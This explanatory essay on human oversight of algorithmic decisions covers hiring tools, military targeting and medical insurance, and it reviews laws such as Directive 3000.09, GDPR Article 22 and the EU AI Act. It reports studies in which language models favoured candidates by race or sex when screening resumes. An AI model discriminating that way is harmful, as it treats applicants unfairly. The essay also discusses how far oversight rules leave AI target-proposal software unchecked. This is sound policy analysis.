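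In an early test of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three embedding models to compare more than 500 CVs with more than 500 job descriptions. Embedding models turn texts into numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1 per cent. These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not by how much.

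Gao and colleagues tested 14 chatbot models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created about 24,000 pairs of candidates for some 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements from large American companies. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The researchers asked the models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate a telephone interview.

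The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. This bias was slightly larger than that of human recruiters, who favoured white names by 1.6 points in a recent field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The results for sex were similar, with most of the newer models favouring women. The table shows four of the models for which Gao and colleagues give results for both race and sex.

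| Model | Advantage for white names (percentage points) | Advantage for men (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear difference) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear difference) | +0.11 (no clear difference) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, but the study included only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about that whole generation. The study also used mostly smaller or cheaper models, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer's tool might add its own instructions or let the model reason, and either could change the result.

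Whether such gaps matter depends on how selective the employer is. If a model accepts 90 per cent of one group and 88 per cent of the other, the impact ratio is 0.98. If it accepts 10 per cent and 8 per cent, the gap is still two percentage points, but the ratio falls to 0.8.

Comparing two names can also miss part of the bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs that had names with CVs that had none. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score whenever the CV had a Black, Hispanic or white name. A test that compared only Black and white names might have found nothing unusual. A Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores when the CV had either a man's or a woman's name.

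The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers of different races and rated their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. When an advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, ratings were lowest for Black characters, at about 6.8, and differed negligibly between men and women of the same race. The ratings show how models portray applicants and don't measure how real people respond, but they suggest that a model could behave well with one advertisement and badly with another.

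So the direction of bias in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict its direction in the next. A company that adjusted its process in 2023 to help Black applicants, then switched to a newer model, could now be disadvantaging white applicants. The company would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which may happen several times within New York's one-year limit.

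### Do managers improve on the test's choices?

Managers may not correct the mistakes of a tool that fails an audit, even if their employer says they do. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people mostly copied a biased AI's preferences. Managers who think for themselves may not choose better either.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red (least promising). Turnover was a serious problem in these jobs, so the researchers mainly measured how long people stayed. New hires stayed about 15 per cent longer after the companies introduced the test. On average, hires rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 17 days longer than those rated red.

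Managers could still hire a yellow when a green was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions had hires who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Greens whom managers passed over at first but hired later also stayed longer than the yellows the managers had preferred.

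The researchers had output data for some of the workers and found no sign that managers made exceptions to get better work in return for a shorter stay, which could have been a sensible choice. A more serious problem is that some of the exceptions may not have been real. If a green applicant took another job before the manager could make an offer, the manager would appear in the records to have preferred a yellow.

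The study was also not a randomised trial, because managers chose how many exceptions to make. If a workplace is unpleasant, its best applicants could withdraw before they start and the people it does hire could soon leave, which would make its manager's exceptions look harmful. The researchers adjusted for many differences between workplaces but could not adjust for all of them.

Even if the result is entirely causal, it describes managers' exceptions on average. A manager who overrules the test twice a year may have an excellent reason each time, though one who overrules it in a third of cases may be mostly guessing. The study therefore supports asking managers to explain their exceptions, and perhaps limiting them, more than banning them. How long people stay also can't show whether the exceptions made hiring fairer. To find out, a company would have to compare impact ratios before and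 after its managers' changes.

### How would the rejected applicants have done?

Both the audits and Hoffman and colleagues' study lack outcome data for rejected applicants, because companies almost never learn how those people would have performed.

Suppose a company hires 20 of 100 applicants and 15 of them do well. Its success rate is 75 per cent, but that doesn't show how many of the 80 people it rejected would also have done well. The number could be anything from zero to 80, so the company may have found every suitable applicant or only 15 out of 95.

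The impact ratio avoids this problem because it requires only the number of people selected, but for the same reason it can't show why a group's ratio is low. A ratio of 0.7 could result from a tool that undervalues women, a real difference in experience between the men and women who applied, or both. To separate these explanations, the employer would have to know how men and women with the same score perform, including those whose scores were too low to get them hired.

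Missing outcomes can also make a tool's mistakes permanent. If a program wrongly gives low scores to people without degrees, the company will hire hardly any of them. Next year's training data will then contain almost nobody whose job performance could show that the program was wrong.

Differences between managers can help employers estimate how some rejected applicants would have done. Suppose a company randomly assigns applicants to two managers, so that each gets 100 similar people. The strict manager hires ten, of whom eight do well. The lenient manager hires 20, of whom 13 do well. If the lenient manager's 20 include the kind of people the strict manager would have hired, then five of the other ten did well. The applicants whom the strict manager only just rejected would therefore have had about an even chance of doing well. Employers can't use this method to estimate how applicants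 whom both managers would reject would have done.

A company could read a random sample of applications from those applicants to see who looks suitable, but it would have to hire some of them to find out how they perform. Some would probably do badly and the employer would bear the loss, so hiring them is easier to justify for a call centre with hundreds of vacancies than for a small firm with one.

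### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Hiring auditors usually know whom the tool selected but not how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. People who investigate air strikes, by contrast, can sometimes find out who died but often not whether AI helped to select the target.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) tried to work around this with Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007. According to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. The analysis compares the two years before that with the two years after. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds the number of deaths per strike.

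| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

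The United States also changed its rules shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike there would harm no civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike without AI. The looser standard for civilian harm and the lower level of approval changed which errors were tolerable and who could accept them, so the goal of the process changed at almost the same time as the software.

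Maven could still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, which would fit the rise in strikes. Manson reports that its first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But the models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, and the investigation concludes that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Its narrower claim that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia is reasonable, though the figures do not show that AI increased harm either.

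The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies on local reports, and much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its archived dataset, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions over almost 19 years. The minimum figures for just the four years in the table add up to 104, so the new analysis seems to include some allegations that the lower estimate leaves out.

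The official count was far lower. In early 2020 US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, maintained that more than a decade of attacks there had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2020). More recent official figures are harder to find because the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

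The military sometimes accepts outsiders' findings. In its report on civilian harm in 2025, the Pentagon acknowledged three incidents in Yemen that had killed 153 civilians. Airwars had referred all three to the military, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had documented at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign, so the Pentagon recognised most of the deaths but only about a tenth of the incidents.

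Even an official investigation may not reveal what the AI did. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the hundreds of American civilian harm assessments the organisation has reviewed did not examine the technology used to choose targets. A military spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military later said it could not tell whether AI had contributed. If the military recorded how Maven was used in every strike, investigators could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to allow for officers using Maven on harder or easier targets, but they would no longer have to treat everything that changed in Somalia after December 2017 as a possible effect of AI.

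## Which stages do laws and military rules reserve for a person?

Most rules on human control reserve a late stage, usually execution, for a person and leave open who sets the goal or draws up the options. But the worst errors in the earlier cases began well before final approval. An out-of-date record reportedly made the school in Minab a target, and a health programme overlooked sick patients because its software predicted cost rather than illness.

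| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it reserves for a person | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | 2023 version public, revision ordered | Choosing the target, except with certain reviewed or exempt weapons | Software that finds, ranks and proposes targets |
| US Senate's defence bill | Not yet law | The decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and some judgement in planning attacks | How much judgement, and AI in nuclear targeting |
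| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | In force | Decisions that seriously affect someone, with exceptions | The goal, and scores that have little influence |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The power to override a high-risk system | How many errors people catch, and all military uses |
| California's law on insurance denials | In force | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | Approving care |
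| New York City's hiring law | In force | Nothing, but it requires an audit | Tools that employers say only inform a human choice |

### Choosing the target

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

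The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator could select a particular formation of tanks, but could not select all tanks of a certain model as a group.

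Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces can use it. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if they target objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles seems to qualify for this exemption, although Patriots killed three airmen in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the need is urgent.

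So the directive permits some weapons to attack with no human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said the same of the 2012 version and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Yet a defense official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of how American forces have used these weapons, but the directive does not require it.

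Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator only has to decide which targets to attack. Software may find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot. This keeps part of the execution stage in human hands and lets a machine do most of the information gathering and option generation.

### Software that is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that delivers the force, although the software commanding it increasingly makes the important choices. CSIS would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

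This would close a gap, but it would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it. Maven helps choose and rank targets, and a commander then approves the strike, so the software does not act without further intervention. A rule would have to cover software that only makes proposals to regulate the list the commander chooses from. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also says it is unclear where AI agents that suggest courses of action would fall under the current definitions.

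The phrase "appropriate levels" is also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew under missile attack has less time than a planner choosing a bridge to bomb next week. But such a flexible standard is hard to break, since a military could argue that 20 seconds of judgement was appropriate in a fast-moving war.

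Just Security gives an example in which even the choice of target becomes unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but each drone would now have to determine which tanks in the area had belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether the person's original choice still covers those attacks.

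### An overdue revision

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update is meant to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum's instructions for the update do not mention human judgement, but they refer to its general policy, which makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct.

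The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have become public by early December. Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon is late or has withheld the new version, as it did with the revised targeting doctrine in April. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. But the defense official who spoke to NOTUS after the June order still described Directive 3000.09 as the department's policy.

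A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). He also asked who was responsible for reducing the risk to civilians from both. His questions cover the option-generation stage, which the directive leaves out.

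Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027 and that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January. The command could therefore take shape before the public sees the rules for its weapons.

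### What the Senate's defence bill would add

A department can rewrite its own directive but needs Congress to change a law. Michael Horowitz worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the study in which people identified aeroplanes. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, but thought Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human judgement into law.

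The Senate Armed Services Committee included such a provision in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. According to NOTUS, the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement. This goes further than the directive because planning includes drawing up the options, and the ban would presumably apply to software that is not part of a weapon. But the bill does not define the appropriate level either.

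Some of its other requirements are more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists ways for operators to intervene, monitoring data for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators at the assessment stage, where they have struggled to find out what the AI contributed to a strike. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would have to check whether the systems work in realistic conditions.

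The bill's nuclear provision is clearer but narrow. It would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, so a president could still choose from a list of targets that a program had drawn up. It also would not cover AI that gives a false warning of attack, the kind of mistake Petrov had to catch in 1983.

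The provision is not yet law. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote on 14 July to begin considering the bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes. Senators made a new motion on 27 July. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that favours the Senate's stronger requirements for human oversight, says in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft lacks them. The requirements could disappear if the House and Senate negotiate a joint text.

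### Can a supplier set the limit?

For a time, one of the clearest limits on military AI was a company's terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch describes as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. This limit reserved for a person roughly the same choice as the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does. It still allowed Claude to be used in the earlier stages, as it was in Maven.

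The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant temporary exceptions.

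The government's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. CSIS also argues that military software this important should not depend on the decisions of a chief executive. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company can change its terms at any time. But a company that knows its model makes dangerous errors may have good reason to restrict it. If suppliers can no longer do so, protection against those errors will depend more on public rules, which do not yet define how much human judgement is enough.

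### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention since 2013. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

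The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention, so the new rules will probably focus on the last stages of a decision too. They might not cover software that recommends targets to an officer. Just Security warns that disagreement about definitions has already delayed the talks, and countries that use the same words for different things may struggle to agree on rules. A shared definition would make it easier to tell whether a state had broken the rules, but it would also show every military what it could automate without breaking them.

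### When a score is already the decision

European law goes further in examining what comes before the final approval. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

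Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have to explain the result, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender might not know how the agency calculated the score.

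This ruling matters beyond lending. If a program ranks 1,000 job applicants and a manager interviews only the first 20, the ranking largely determines the outcome for the other 980, even though the manager chooses whom to hire. Under the court's reasoning, the ranking could count as an automated decision about those 980. The protection would then cover the option-generation stage, which the program performed.

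It is harder to say how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If a bank lent to 30 per cent of people with poor scores, its reliance would be less obvious. Even frequent agreement with the score would not prove strong reliance, because a careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate program. A court would need to know what other evidence the bank examined and whether that evidence ever changed the outcome.

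Article 22 does not require a person to set the goal. A lender might decide that avoiding one default is worth refusing ten reliable borrowers, and an employee could conscientiously apply that policy to every application. A person would then decide each case, but the most important choice, the policy itself, would be the same for every applicant, and Article 22 would not cover it.

### The duty to make oversight possible

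Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

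The act treats many hiring tools and medical devices as high-risk, but it excludes systems used solely for military purposes. Article 14 was due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone this until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they agreed to postpone it until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 mostly protects verification and the power to override. Unlike a rule that requires only a signature, it covers what the person can see and do. But it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from flawed advice, so a hospital could train its staff, give them an override button and still have reviewers who miss most of the program's mistakes.

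### Human discretion as an exemption

California has a more targeted rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software can still approve care alone. This division makes sense if wrongly refusing care does more harm than paying for unnecessary care.

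The law also requires the reviewer to do more than sign. A Cigna doctor who signed denials without opening a file could hardly have considered each patient's history. A regulator would still need records of what the doctor opened and for how long. The insurer keeps much of its influence over the goal, because it can decide which claims the software approves and which a doctor must examine.

Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, human discretion can remove a tool from the law's scope. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

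An employer that gives a program's score 40 per cent of the weight and the interview 60 per cent could say that the law does not apply. But if managers interview only people with high scores, the score has already eliminated everyone else. The city could argue that the score carried all the weight at the screening stage, but few employers will say so themselves.

The experiment on biased recommendations suggests that a tool can remain influential even when a person makes the final choice, because people who were free to choose mostly copied the AI's preferences. This exemption assumes the opposite. An employer with an unaudited tool and an inattentive recruiter may therefore cause more harm than one that openly lets the tool decide and publishes the audit results.

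Ordinary discrimination law does not depend on this distinction. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

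This ruling and the one in June 2026 on class-action claims show that a supplier may be held responsible for the stage its software controls, even if a person at another company makes the final choice. Neither ruling establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone. This kind of rule doesn't reserve any stage for a human, but it gives the supplier and the employer a reason to find out whether the screening is biased.

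### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green compared 41 policies that call for it with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people usually can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The requirement then makes a flawed tool seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing it, and lets agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to that person.

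An ineffective human reviewer can make a city's decision worse by leading it to accept a program it would have rejected without one. The Pentagon's critics make a similar complaint about war. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, considers the Senate's provision a step forward but warns that without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve only the appearance of human control.

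Green would move the main check to the institution that wants the tool. Before using it, an agency would have to justify why an algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and evidence, and could reject the tool. This brings human judgement into goal selection, when people can still question whether a program should predict cost or illness.

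Parts of Directive 3000.09 already resemble this proposal. Before forces receive an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that tests have shown its displays, training and procedures allow appropriate human judgement. They must also check that someone will monitor changes in how and where forces use the weapon. These requirements are stricter than a promise that an operator will be present. But the officials belong to the organisation that wants the weapon, the public has no say, and targeting software does not go through this review.

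Institutional review can become a formality too. A hospital committee approving its fiftieth program may read the file no more carefully than a tired doctor reads a scan. An approval, like a bias audit, goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

A second reply to Green is to keep the human role but make other people responsible for designing it well. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should treat the person and the machine as one system and decide what the person is there to do. If the person is there to catch errors, the designer must give them enough time and independent evidence. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions shape the outcome more as a system becomes more autonomous. A duty on developers would therefore fall on people with real control over the result.

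Green's evidence also does not show that every form of oversight fails. The German safety net worked partly because each alert gave radiologists a specific question and the images they needed to answer it. An oversight rule could require evidence that human review works in each use. For example, if an employer claimed an exemption under New York's law because its recruiters decide for themselves, the law could first require the employer to show that they find suitable applicants whom the tool ranked low.
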